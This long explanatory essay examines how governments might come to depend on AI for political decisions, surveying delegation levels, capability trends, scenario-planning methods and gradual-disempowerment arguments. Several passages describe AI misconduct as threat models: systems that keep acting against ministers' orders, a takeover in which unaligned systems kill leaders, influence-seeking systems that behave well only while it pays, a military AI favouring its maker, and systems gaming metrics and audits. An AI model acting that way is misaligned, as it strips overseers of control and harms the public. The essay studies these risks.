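# How Humanity Might Come to Rely on Machines for Crucial Political Decisions: Scenarios, Pressures and Evidence

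## What it means to rely on a machine for a political decision

A community relies politically on artificial intelligence (AI) when its binding decisions depend on what AI systems produce, even if the law still assigns those decisions to people. A government can come to rely on AI on purpose, by giving a system formal powers, or by habit, if officials follow a system's advice for so long that they can no longer decide without it. The subject belongs partly to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, and partly to much older debates about expertise, emergency powers and consent. It has drawn more attention in the 2020s, as AI systems have begun to complete work that takes skilled people hours or days.

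A political decision is a choice that binds a whole community, including the people who disagree with it. Examples are a law, a budget, a declaration of emergency or a use of force. This distinguishes it from most decisions machines already make. A protective relay on a power line disconnects a fault in a fraction of a second without human approval, but nobody considers that a political decision. The relay applies a rule that engineers wrote for a narrow case in which hardly anyone's interests conflict. Cutting off one region to save another is closer to a political decision because the regions' interests conflict, even if the same switches are used.

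### From advice to decision

Delegation means giving a machine a part, small or very large, in a decision. Suppose that on a January night, malicious software is spreading through the computers that control a country's power grid. The cabinet can shut down the northern half of the grid, which will probably stop the spread but will leave four million people without heating. Or it can keep everything running and risk wrecking transformers that would take a year to replace. It must also decide whether to declare an emergency and whether to strike back at the state it suspects.

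At the lowest level of reliance, the machine provides information. It reads the traffic from thousands of substations and shows the ministers which ones the attackers have reached and which they are likely to reach next. The ministers still weigh the evidence, but the machine has already done part of the weighing if its map marks the north in red and leaves out the doubts about the south.

One step up, the machine recommends cutting power to the north within twenty minutes and estimates the deaths and damage for each alternative, but nothing happens until the cabinet agrees. At the next step, the machine acts unless a human objects. It announces that it will open the northern breakers in four minutes, and the ministers may stop it. At the last step, it decides without review, and the cabinet learns about the blackout after it has begun.

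The largest change on this ladder comes between the recommendation and the veto, because silence then counts as consent, and committees very easily fail to respond. If a system needs approval to shut down the grid in the north, a cabinet that is divided, asleep or out of reach leaves the grid running, but if the system needs only the absence of an objection, the shutdown goes ahead.

Whether the last step leaves people in charge depends on how much ministers left open in the instructions they wrote beforehand. If the cabinet has ordered the system to isolate any substation that shows a particular kind of intrusion, it has more or less made the decision in advance, as the engineers did with the relay. But if the instruction is to minimise harm to the country, the machine has to work out whether a week of cold in the north is worse than a year of rationing everywhere.

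A government can also rely on a system to different degrees for different decisions, so we learn very little from hearing that the government "uses AI in emergencies". On the same night, the system might isolate single substations without review, recommend a regional shutdown, and only inform ministers about who was behind the attack.

### Authority in law and reliance in fact

The ladder describes the formal roles of humans and machines, which can differ greatly from their actual control over the outcome. De facto reliance means that humans keep the legal power to decide but in practice cannot, or do not, depart from the machine's answer.

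Suppose the cabinet has kept its system at the second step, so that every shutdown needs a minister's signature. The recommendation arrives twenty minutes before the deadline. The grid operator let its own analysts go some years ago, and the system is now the only source of information about the network. A minister who wrongly overrules the advice will have to explain to an inquiry why four million people lost their heating or why the grid was ruined, while a minister who follows it can point to the advice. The signature is legally valid, but it is hard to see what would lead the minister to withhold it.

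A cabinet with a formal veto, a week to use it and its own engineers could well be less reliant than this one, though it is a step higher on the ladder. How often ministers agree with the machine is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. A cabinet that has accepted every recommendation for five years may have checked each one and found it sound, or it may have had no way of checking. The difference is whether the ministers could have reached another answer and acted on it in the time they had.

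Relying on a machine in these ways differs from AI takeover, in which AI systems take power against human wishes. The grid case would become a takeover if the ministers ordered the breakers closed again and the system kept them open in pursuit of some aim of its own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, treats AI takeover as one danger and the possibility that people cede control, deliberately or bit by bit, as another. A third is that the people who control the most capable AI use it to take over from everyone else. These dangers are connected. In discussing legal rights for AI systems, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that wider freedoms could make a coordinated takeover much easier, since the systems would start from a stronger position. The same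 reasoning applies to a system that already operates the breakers, because it has less left to seize.

The likelihood of a takeover depends a good deal on alignment, which means that an AI system's aims and conduct match what the people it serves intend or value. When the system serves a government, those people may want different things. The cabinet may intend to keep the capital lit no matter what, and the northern towns may value their heating, so a system faithful to the ministers could fail the northerners completely. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a constitutional version of the problem. Developers might tell an AI system both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the President's orders. If an order seems to conflict with the Constitution, how confident must the system be before it refuses? They want developers to settle such cases beforehand in the model specification, the document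 that sets out how a system should behave.

Ministers would still be relying on a system if it were aligned, and it could misread the intrusion even with impeccable aims. They would probably rely more on a system that is both aligned and competent than on a poor one, because they would seldom find a reason to overrule it.

### Why the pace of progress matters

A cabinet can make a sensible arrangement for using an AI system and find a year later that the arrangement covers a very different one. Governments work around annual budgets and terms of office, but the best-known measurements suggest that AI abilities change faster than that. Ministers who review delegations on the usual schedule may therefore fall behind the changes in the systems they rely on.

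METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon as its central measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the term refers to the difficulty of a task, not how long a machine can run by itself. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems that work through many steps using software tools, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

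That length was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace holds, task length will double about 3.3 times within one annual budget cycle, growing roughly tenfold. A finance ministry that began its budget round with agents at a task length of 27 hours would finish it with agents at about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

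The tasks behind METR's standard measure come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR warns that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which would be too low for anyone in charge of a power grid. METR found that on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a minister would want to know which group a problem fell into before relying on the model.

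METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the results were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to political decision-making than debugging is, though neither is political.

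Figures from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. The share is 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar company data to argue that METR's trend badly overstates what AI does in real work, and that the gap is widening. Naam has a good case about the level, but OpenAI's 46% was up from 23% in March, seven months earlier, which suggests that institutions do not have much time.

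This uneven progress is perhaps more troubling for the cabinet than uniform progress would be. METR measures tasks similar to tracing an intrusion through a network, but not ones like deciding who should go without heat. Ministers still make that decision, but it depends on the machine's account of the facts, and the machine is improving fastest at the part of the night's work they are least able to check.

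### Decisions that can wait and decisions that cannot

The pace could also rise through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Some evidence suggests that the early part of this process has begun. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how firm that estimate is.

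MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a full explosion would do to decision-making. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. When they wrote, in early 2025, the cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year and the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold, which together would support a 25-fold yearly increase in AI research effort. While AI effort is small compared with human effort, this growth barely changes the total. Once the two are equal, another year of it would raise the total about thirteenfold, from two units to 26. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade is likely. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

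The conclusion depends on AI becoming a real substitute for human researchers, and OpenAI's figures describe something well short of that. Somebody also has to turn a discovery into a working technology and use it before a minister faces a decision. But if the acceleration comes, new weapons, new means of persuasion and claims to resources in space would raise consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and people would not think any faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within a single day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

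A natural reply is to leave all these problems to better machines. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, turns out misaligned, the other problems will hardly matter, and if it turns out aligned, it can solve them. On that reasoning, only alignment needs work now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. They see limited value in preparing today for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably arrive late, when far better advice is available. Governments can even postpone some questions deliberately. States could agree to send no settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that a better-advised generation can decide how to divide the stars.

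Other decisions come too early for superintelligent advice. A group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country before any superintelligence existed to advise against it, and the same group would then control the adviser. AI may also disrupt public reasoning before it can help repair it. Some decisions must be made soon even though their consequences lie far off. States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may shape the size of later drone armies. Treaties take years to negotiate, and elections and appointments held today determine who will be in office when rapid AI progress begins.

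The United States and China could each promise that, if they won the race to superintelligence, they would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having everything. The average amount is the same, but the first fifth matters far more to a country than the last. They would have to make this agreement while the outcome was still uncertain, because a side that had already won would have no reason to sign.

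The imaginary cabinet's problem is one of the decisions that cannot wait. Ministers have to choose before the attack who may black out the north and on whose advice, and that choice gets harder to revisit once the analysts have gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend that governments remove the procurement and secrecy rules that keep officials from using capable AI, so that officials have good advice when they need it. This is sensible, but it also brings officials closer to being unable to manage without the machine.

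### Five views of where this leads

The drift view is that reliance will grow through many small, sensible steps whose combined effect no one considers, and may end in gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture. The rivalry view is that competition will drive reliance, because governments that fear a faster or better-advised opponent will delegate even if they don't want to. The handover view is that people may be better off if trustworthy machines govern, and that they may rightly choose this. The human-primacy view is that people must keep the final say over political decisions even if the decisions are somewhat worse. This view has become more urgent in the late-2026 dispute over handing power to AI, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #196* (2026). The slow-change view is that institutions absorb technology so slowly that political reliance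 will stay limited and governable.

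## How scenario planners construct these futures, and what a scenario can show

The five views disagree about a future nobody can observe, so their supporters often argue through scenarios. A scenario is a structured account of one possible future, written to explore consequences rather than predict the most likely outcome. Planners can build one in several ways, and the method they choose limits what a government can learn from it about its own reliance on AI.

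### War plans and oil prices

Herman Kahn turned scenarios into a planning tool at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force on nuclear strategy in the 1950s. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a war, so generals had no record to learn from. Kahn would start from a specific crisis, such as a blockade of Berlin, and write down what one government might do, how the other would read it, and which options each had left. He then looked for points where a different decision would have changed the outcome. In his 1965 book *On Escalation*, he arranged the steps from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war as a ladder of 44 rungs, with the possibility of stopping at each. But he based the order of the rungs on his own reasoning, and no real crisis has escalated far enough to test it.

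Pierre Wack, a planner at Royal Dutch Shell, took up Kahn's approach around 1970. His team's first scenarios combined high and low values of the obvious uncertainties, and Shell's managers could not use them. Wack then separated what was already settled from what was still open. He compared the settled part to monsoon rain at the head of the Ganges, which makes a flood downstream certain within days. Some oil-producing states with small populations were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output to match Western demand. Wack concluded that the oil price would jump within a few years, and Shell's managers had worked through that possibility before it happened in late 1973. This is the standard success story of scenario planning, but much of it comes from Wack himself, and companies whose scenarios misled them have had less reason to publish.

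Wack's distinction is useful in the scenario of the cabinet facing an attack on its power grid. Whether AI progress is fast or slow, a planner can take it as given that ministers cannot get the grid operator's analysts back in one night if the operator has let them go.

### Grids and combinations

Many planners now use a two-axis grid, which Peter Schwartz, a later head of scenario planning at Shell, did much to popularise. They list the forces that might shape the future, pick the two that seem most important and most uncertain, and draw them as crossed lines. They then write a story for each of the four quarters. For the cabinet, one line could be the speed of AI progress and the other whether the government keeps its own experts. In the story for the quarter with fast progress and no experts, ministers sign whatever the machine recommends.

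A grid is easy to remember, but it leaves out everything that isn't on its axes. This one omits the hostile state behind the attack, which supporters of the rivalry view would put first. The axes may also be connected. If fast progress is the reason a ministry dismisses its experts, as it could be, the quarter with fast progress and plenty of experts would be much less likely than its equal size on the grid suggests.

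Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more factors. The planner lists the uncertain factors, gives each a few possible values, writes out every combination and removes those that contradict themselves. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used this method for a set of AI scenarios published in July 2025. Its researchers began with 25 factors and set aside those that were mainly causes or consequences of others, which left nine. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on advanced AI.

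Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The researchers shortened the list by excluding pairs and triplets of answers they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They excluded an arms race between the United States and China without AI that greatly speeds up research, because they doubted that governments would otherwise make AI a security priority. Excluding this pair removes a quarter of the list, leaving 384. They also excluded worlds with no international agreement in which one developer leads all others by a year while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. That removes an eighth of the remainder, leaving 336. Finally, they excluded worlds in which powerful models can be freely downloaded but nobody misuses them on a large scale, leaving 252.

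The Centre's researchers excluded the last combination for different reasons. They thought futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers, and they wanted a manageable number of scenarios. They did not consider the combination unlikely, so the share of bad outcomes in the final set is not evidence of how probable bad outcomes are. The researchers also considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

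The Centre sorted the surviving combinations into about ten storylines and showed drafts to 20 experts from outside the AI industry. Some of their criticism changed the storylines. In the draft, the arms race led to open conflict, but reviewers described a long, tense stand-off as another possibility, so the Centre wrote both endings.

None of the nine factors concerns how far governments adopt AI. The researchers considered including rapid uptake, defined as more than a billion weekly users, but left it out because they saw it as a consequence of what AI systems can do and how developers compete. The writers therefore add political reliance to the scenarios only after deciding how the technology develops. Supporters of the slow-change view deny that adoption follows from capability, so the scenarios, which assume it does, can't count as evidence against them.

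### Who decides in the Centre's ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' overview, *The future of AI*, arranges the scenarios mainly by how fast AI progresses and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full stories of five scenarios, each with two endings. The endings are set between 2028 and 2032, apart from one distant epilogue.

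| Scenario | Ending | Who makes the public decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI progress stalls | A Bright Winter | Governments, with AI as an ordinary tool |
| | Decentralised Mayhem | Governments, with new emergency powers against cybercrime |
| Big AI: a few firms dominate | The Agent Economy | People, who oversee AI in critical decisions |
| | Silicon Blackmail | Elected governments, within limits that three companies set |
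| Diplomacy: an AI system's escape alarms states | Licensed Utopia | Treaty states, which vote on how capable AI may become |
| | Unstable Pause | The US and Chinese leaders, each afraid of falling behind |
| Arms Race: the US and China militarise AI | Hot War | Political leaders, and commanders who defer to automated systems |
| | Multipolar World | Three rival blocs, which inspect one another |
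| Take-off: AI speeds up its own development | The Cognitive Revolution | AI systems, which consult people |
| | Loss of Control | AI systems, at first unofficially and then by force |

In Silicon Blackmail, three American companies hold about 85% of the market for advanced AI. When the EU tries to tighten its data rules, they warn that they may leave Europe. European businesses can't work without the systems, so the EU backs down. By 2029, elections still take place, but legislators write laws with the companies' likely reaction in mind. No machine governs in this scenario, but reliance on AI for ordinary work has become political reliance on the people who own it. The Diplomacy scenario has a smaller case of the same problem. During US trials of a military AI system, auditors find that it keeps recommending strategies that favour the company that built it.

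In Hot War, both sides have largely automated their command structures, and retaliatory strikes launch within seconds. Human leaders still make the biggest decisions. The Chinese president orders strikes on American data centres, and the US government warns that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike. But automated exchanges have already created much of the situation these leaders face.

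The Take-off scenario has the clearest case of de facto reliance. By 2030, AI systems run whole organisations, and the people nominally in charge approve their recommendations. A year earlier those people still overruled the systems, but they have since learned that the AI is nearly always right. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, AI systems make people healthier, safer and richer than ever, although some occasionally divert resources to mathematical problems they have come to care about. In the other, most of the systems were never aligned, and in early 2032 drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day.

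The two endings share every event up to 2030, so ministers would have had the same record of excellent advice in both and could not have used it to tell which ending was coming. One coherent story in which a machine gives a long run of good advice but is untrustworthy is enough to refute the claim that such a record proves a machine trustworthy. The refutation does not depend on how likely the story is, and the story gives no reason to think that a machine with such a record is in fact untrustworthy.

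Some of the dates in these scenarios have now passed. In Plateau, AI progress has flattened by late 2026, but METR's time horizons were still growing fast that November. In Take-off, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic research by mid-2026, which is fairly close to METR's rough estimate for Anthropic that autumn. These results are evidence against Plateau, but they are much weaker evidence for the later years of Take-off, because a scenario's first year mostly extends trends that its writers could already see.

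Planners also test a policy by asking how it would fare in each scenario. Suppose the government pays to keep its own grid analysts. In A Bright Winter they cost money and catch some of the machine's mistakes. In Silicon Blackmail they give ministers a way to run the grid if the supplier threatens to leave. In Hot War they are too slow to review anything once the attack begins, and late in Take-off they probably can't follow the system's reasoning. The analysts are worth paying for in the slower futures, but in the faster ones ministers would need something else, such as limits written into the system beforehand.

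### A workshop in Ottawa

A workshop brings in people who might have to act on the results. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers had sent them a background paper with the scenarios, so the participants were there mainly to discuss futures that were already written.

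*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios for 2030. The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition among developers. They selected the five scenarios from the resulting 30 combinations, deliberately favouring extreme and neglected ones. Two of the five feature superintelligence that people can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider this highly unlikely by 2030, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it.

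Precarious Precipice is the scenario closest to political reliance. In it, AI outperforms people at many computer tasks but still lacks some key human abilities. A government that adopts too little AI falls behind its rivals, but adopting too much risks failures across connected systems and may leave people with little part in its decisions. Its rivals face the same choice, so it may be unable to stop at a sensible level unless they stop too. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also expect more controllable systems to spread faster, which means that good safety research could increase reliance.

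Their report recommends that governments identify areas, such as nuclear launch and critical infrastructure, where they may need to limit the use of AI or set thresholds for the share of tasks they automate. That is more specific about political reliance than anything in the Centre's stories. But government adoption is again missing from the main variables, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota list it among the other factors that readers may wish to vary. Their 30 combinations therefore can't distinguish a world in which capable AI arrives and ministries hold back from one in which they rush to use it.

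### Reasoning backward from failure

A planner can also begin with an imagined disaster and ask what caused it. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends this method for ordinary projects and calls it a "premortem". Team members imagine that their project has collapsed, and each writes down why. This makes it easier to raise doubts that would otherwise seem disloyal.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, applied the idea to AI in a 2026 lecture. He turned the lecture into an essay for Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He supposes that the arrival of AI with broadly human abilities has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and sorts the possible explanations into groups. People may have used AI to cause a catastrophe, or lost control of it. A small group may have taken power, or authoritarian states may have gained the upper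 hand over democracies. The last possibility is a "hot mess", in which many smaller troubles add up. Barak guesses that this is the most likely explanation if things go badly.

His example of a hot mess begins with job losses that turn the public against AI. Data centre construction slows, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China responds with its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

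Barak, who does not treat growing political reliance as a separate family of scenarios, worries about uneven use of AI within the state. The executive is adopting AI faster than legislatures and courts, which may then be unable to check the executive's power. He wants overseers to have strong AI too, and he opposes ceding more control to a supposedly "good" AI. Machines would watch officials and people would still make the decisions, but every branch of government would use AI more than before.

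Reasoning backward from a failure can suggest which causes deserve attention, but it can't show how likely the failure is. Barak himself thinks things are more likely than not to go well. His preference for the hot mess also partly reflects his definition of it as a catch-all, since a catch-all will often cover the largest share of the possibilities.

### Asking many experts

The Delphi method, another RAND invention, collects judgments from experts without letting the most senior or confident person dominate. Experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm,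 from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They gave power centralisation an 18% chance. Overreliance and unsafe use, one of the categories closest to political reliance, ranked 20th in severity but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most.

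The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people, and warn that security disasters may be easier to picture on such a scale than gradual social change. A slow loss of the ability to govern without machines is that kind of gradual change. But the two questions were answered by different groups, since experts rated severity only in their own areas, while everyone chose from the full list of worries. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, so the order of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages.

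An expert canvass is less structured, since participants do not revise their answers in rounds. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports one from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. According to The Center Square, a news service, the canvass was nonscientific. It ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, and 386 of more than 4,000 invited experts, fewer than one in ten, answered at least part of it. Those who responded may well have been those with the strongest opinions.

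*Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, a summary from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 56% of respondents expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions once it is much more advanced. That wording could describe anything from a map on a minister's screen to a system that cuts the power by itself. The question was also about human decisions in general, so the 56% is not a forecast of political reliance. The respondents' greatest worry was a loss of human agency, but the summary's examples are mostly choices about individuals, such as hiring, loans and medical diagnosis.

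Some of the essays accompanying the canvass are more political. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, imagines AI systems that advise governments and guide armies but turn out to be less loyal than they seemed. The systems might overthrow people suddenly, or people might lose control without noticing. In a third version, some governments keep control of their own systems but can't protect their citizens from everyone else's. This is one respondent's opinion, and the canvass did not ask the others how likely they thought these outcomes were.

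### What the arithmetic allows

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a break in relations would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario could not happen without the break the first group was asked about. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the forecasters seem to have judged how well the story held together.

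A story about the power grid can have the same effect. An AI system proves good at tracing intrusions. The government buys it, the grid operator lays off its analysts, and ministers stop asking for second opinions. Attacks become too fast for the cabinet to meet before responding, and ministers no longer overrule the machine. If each of these six steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader who finds every step convincing could easily estimate it at nearly 80%.

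Even if each particular scenario is unlikely, political reliance on machines may still be likely, because a government could reach it in several ways. Suppose that drift, rivalry and deliberate handover each have a 26% chance of producing it, and that they are independent, so that whether one does so doesn't change the chances for the others. The chance that none of them produces it is 0.74³, or about 40%, which leaves a chance of about 60% that at least one does.

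The three routes are probably not independent, because they all need AI that is good enough to govern with and institutions willing to adopt it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, and that each route then independently has a 52% chance, and otherwise has none. Each route still has a 26% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to about 44%. If the three always happened together, it would be only 26%. The routes could also exclude one another, for instance if a disaster caused by rivalry led states to ban any further delegation. If no two could happen together, the chance of at least one would be 78%. The same three estimates are therefore consistent with anything from 26% to 78%, depending on how the routes are connected.

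Combining the Delphi estimates as if the risks were independent would be the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues warn against it because they did not ask about the risks jointly and think that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. If they were independent, eighteen risks at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years.

The studies are not independent of one another either. The 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included Cass-Beggs, da Mota and two members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the single detailed storyline *AI 2027*. A member of the Centre's staff then took part in the Delphi study. If these projects agree that competition will push governments toward AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from researchers who had never met.

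## Reliance that grows without anyone choosing it

Every step in the story of the grid operator's analysts looked reasonable at the time. The machine traced intrusions better than they did, letting them go clearly saved money, and nobody in the cabinet proposed that a machine should decide who goes without heat. Supporters of the drift view expect most political reliance to develop this way. They also think it can spread far beyond one ministry, because the same small steps may weaken whatever has kept governments responsive to people.

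### Dependence without surrender

Theodore Kaczynski, a terrorist who had taught mathematics at Berkeley, wrote one of the clearest early statements of the view. His bombs killed three people and injured many more between 1978 and 1995. *Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kaczynski, 1995) called for the destruction of modern technology. The Washington Post (1995) printed the manifesto after he promised to stop the attacks if a major newspaper published it.

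Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. In his scenario, society's problems become more complex and the machines more intelligent, so people leave more and more decisions to them because the results are better. He doesn't expect people to hand over all power voluntarily or the machines to seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently. By then people can't switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

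Kaczynski needs both parts of this argument, because the machines would be in effective control only if people couldn't live without them and had nowhere else to get answers. A country that lost its electricity would face disaster too, but electricity doesn't make decisions. A minister who can't follow an engineer's calculations can ask a second engineer. So a lot depends on whether some independent source of advice survives, even if it is only a rival company's system.

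The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He thought Kaczynski had described real dangers but rejected his remedy, arguing that there were too many people and too little nature left for a return to a simpler life. That argument comes close to conceding Kaczynski's point about dependence. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, found the passage in Kurzweil's book and quoted it in a 2000 essay for *Wired*. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy condemned the killings, but he thought the reasoning deserved an answer. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, when Joy was mainly worried about technology that could copy itself destructively. Joy's essay made the passage famous but added little about how a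 government would reach that point of dependence.

### Getting what a machine can measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a mechanism by which this reliance could grow in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the difference between goals that can be reached by trial and error and goals that can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If it wants to help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, it has no quick result to measure, and somebody has to understand the question. Machine learning helps far more with the first task, because a system can test an enormous number of strategies against a score. For the same reason, it helps more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime.

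Suppose a ministry tells an AI system to reduce the number of intrusions that grid operators report. The system can help them block attacks, or it can make the reporting form longer. Either would lower the number, and if lengthening the form is easier, the system will probably find that option by trial and error. If the minister notices and orders an audit to estimate the unreported intrusions, the system may then find ways to lower the audit's estimate without stopping attacks.

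Christiano expects such repairs to work until the systems become so complicated that people can design repairs only by trial and error, which requires another measurable target. Police forces that at first reduced complaints would then suppress them and hide their own failures, and legislation that at first looked responsive would make it harder for voters to see what is wrong.

There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for some time, and the early damage looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying, so informed people can disagree about it in good faith. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano said people couldn't simply undo the changes later because they would have no alternative to the automated system, which would be much more powerful than they are and able to stop them. Nearly all the actors still active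 in the world would oppose a reversal, and most of them would be machines.

The second half of Christiano's essay is about systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more of it. Military leaders might eventually give an order and find that nobody carries it out. That would be a takeover, though drift would have made it much easier. The first half doesn't require any system to seek power, but it does assume a technical failure, in which researchers never manage to build AI that tries to do what its users intend.

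Governments pursued bad targets long before machine learning, as when schools taught to the test. Christiano's argument therefore depends on a widening gap between how well we can pursue measurable goals and unmeasurable ones. METR's results fit this so far, as models have improved fastest on tasks with checkable answers. But these results only show what models can do, and a government that knows its figures are misleading can still ignore them.

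### What states have needed from their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present a more political version of the view, which they say doesn't depend on such a failure. They apply the idea of alignment to whole institutions, so that a state is aligned to the extent that it does what people want. People keep it aligned partly on purpose, by voting and protesting, and partly without trying, because the state can't function unless they work for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may be larger, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a state without it.

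States have needed people's taxes, which gave them a reason to keep people productive. They have also needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, so they had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in February 1918, when many of the soldiers fighting in the First World War still lacked it. Even dictators need police who will obey them, and police can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Officials also apply written rules with some discretion, which can soften a bad law.

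AI could remove these needs one at a time. If AI systems do most of the work, the government will collect most of its revenue from the companies that run them. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending, and introduces a policy so unpopular that a tenth of them emigrate. The state loses about 8% of its revenue. If AI companies instead provide 90% of revenue and people only 10%, the state loses about 1% when the same share of people leave, though people could be just as angry.

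Automated surveillance and weapons would let a government keep order with fewer people who might refuse orders. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws until citizens couldn't understand them without a machine's help. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt these systems because they are cheap and consistent and, if they work as intended, don't take bribes or build power bases of their own. Competition between states adds to the pressure to adopt them.

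Life might well improve at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, in which politicians increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. They call this relative disempowerment, because people live well but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as an inconvenience, and people may struggle to keep basic freedoms or even to feed themselves.

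Kulveit and colleagues offer the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people, as their historical evidence. These governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they tend to be less responsive to everyone else. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Other researchers dispute this, especially for the decades since the 1970s.

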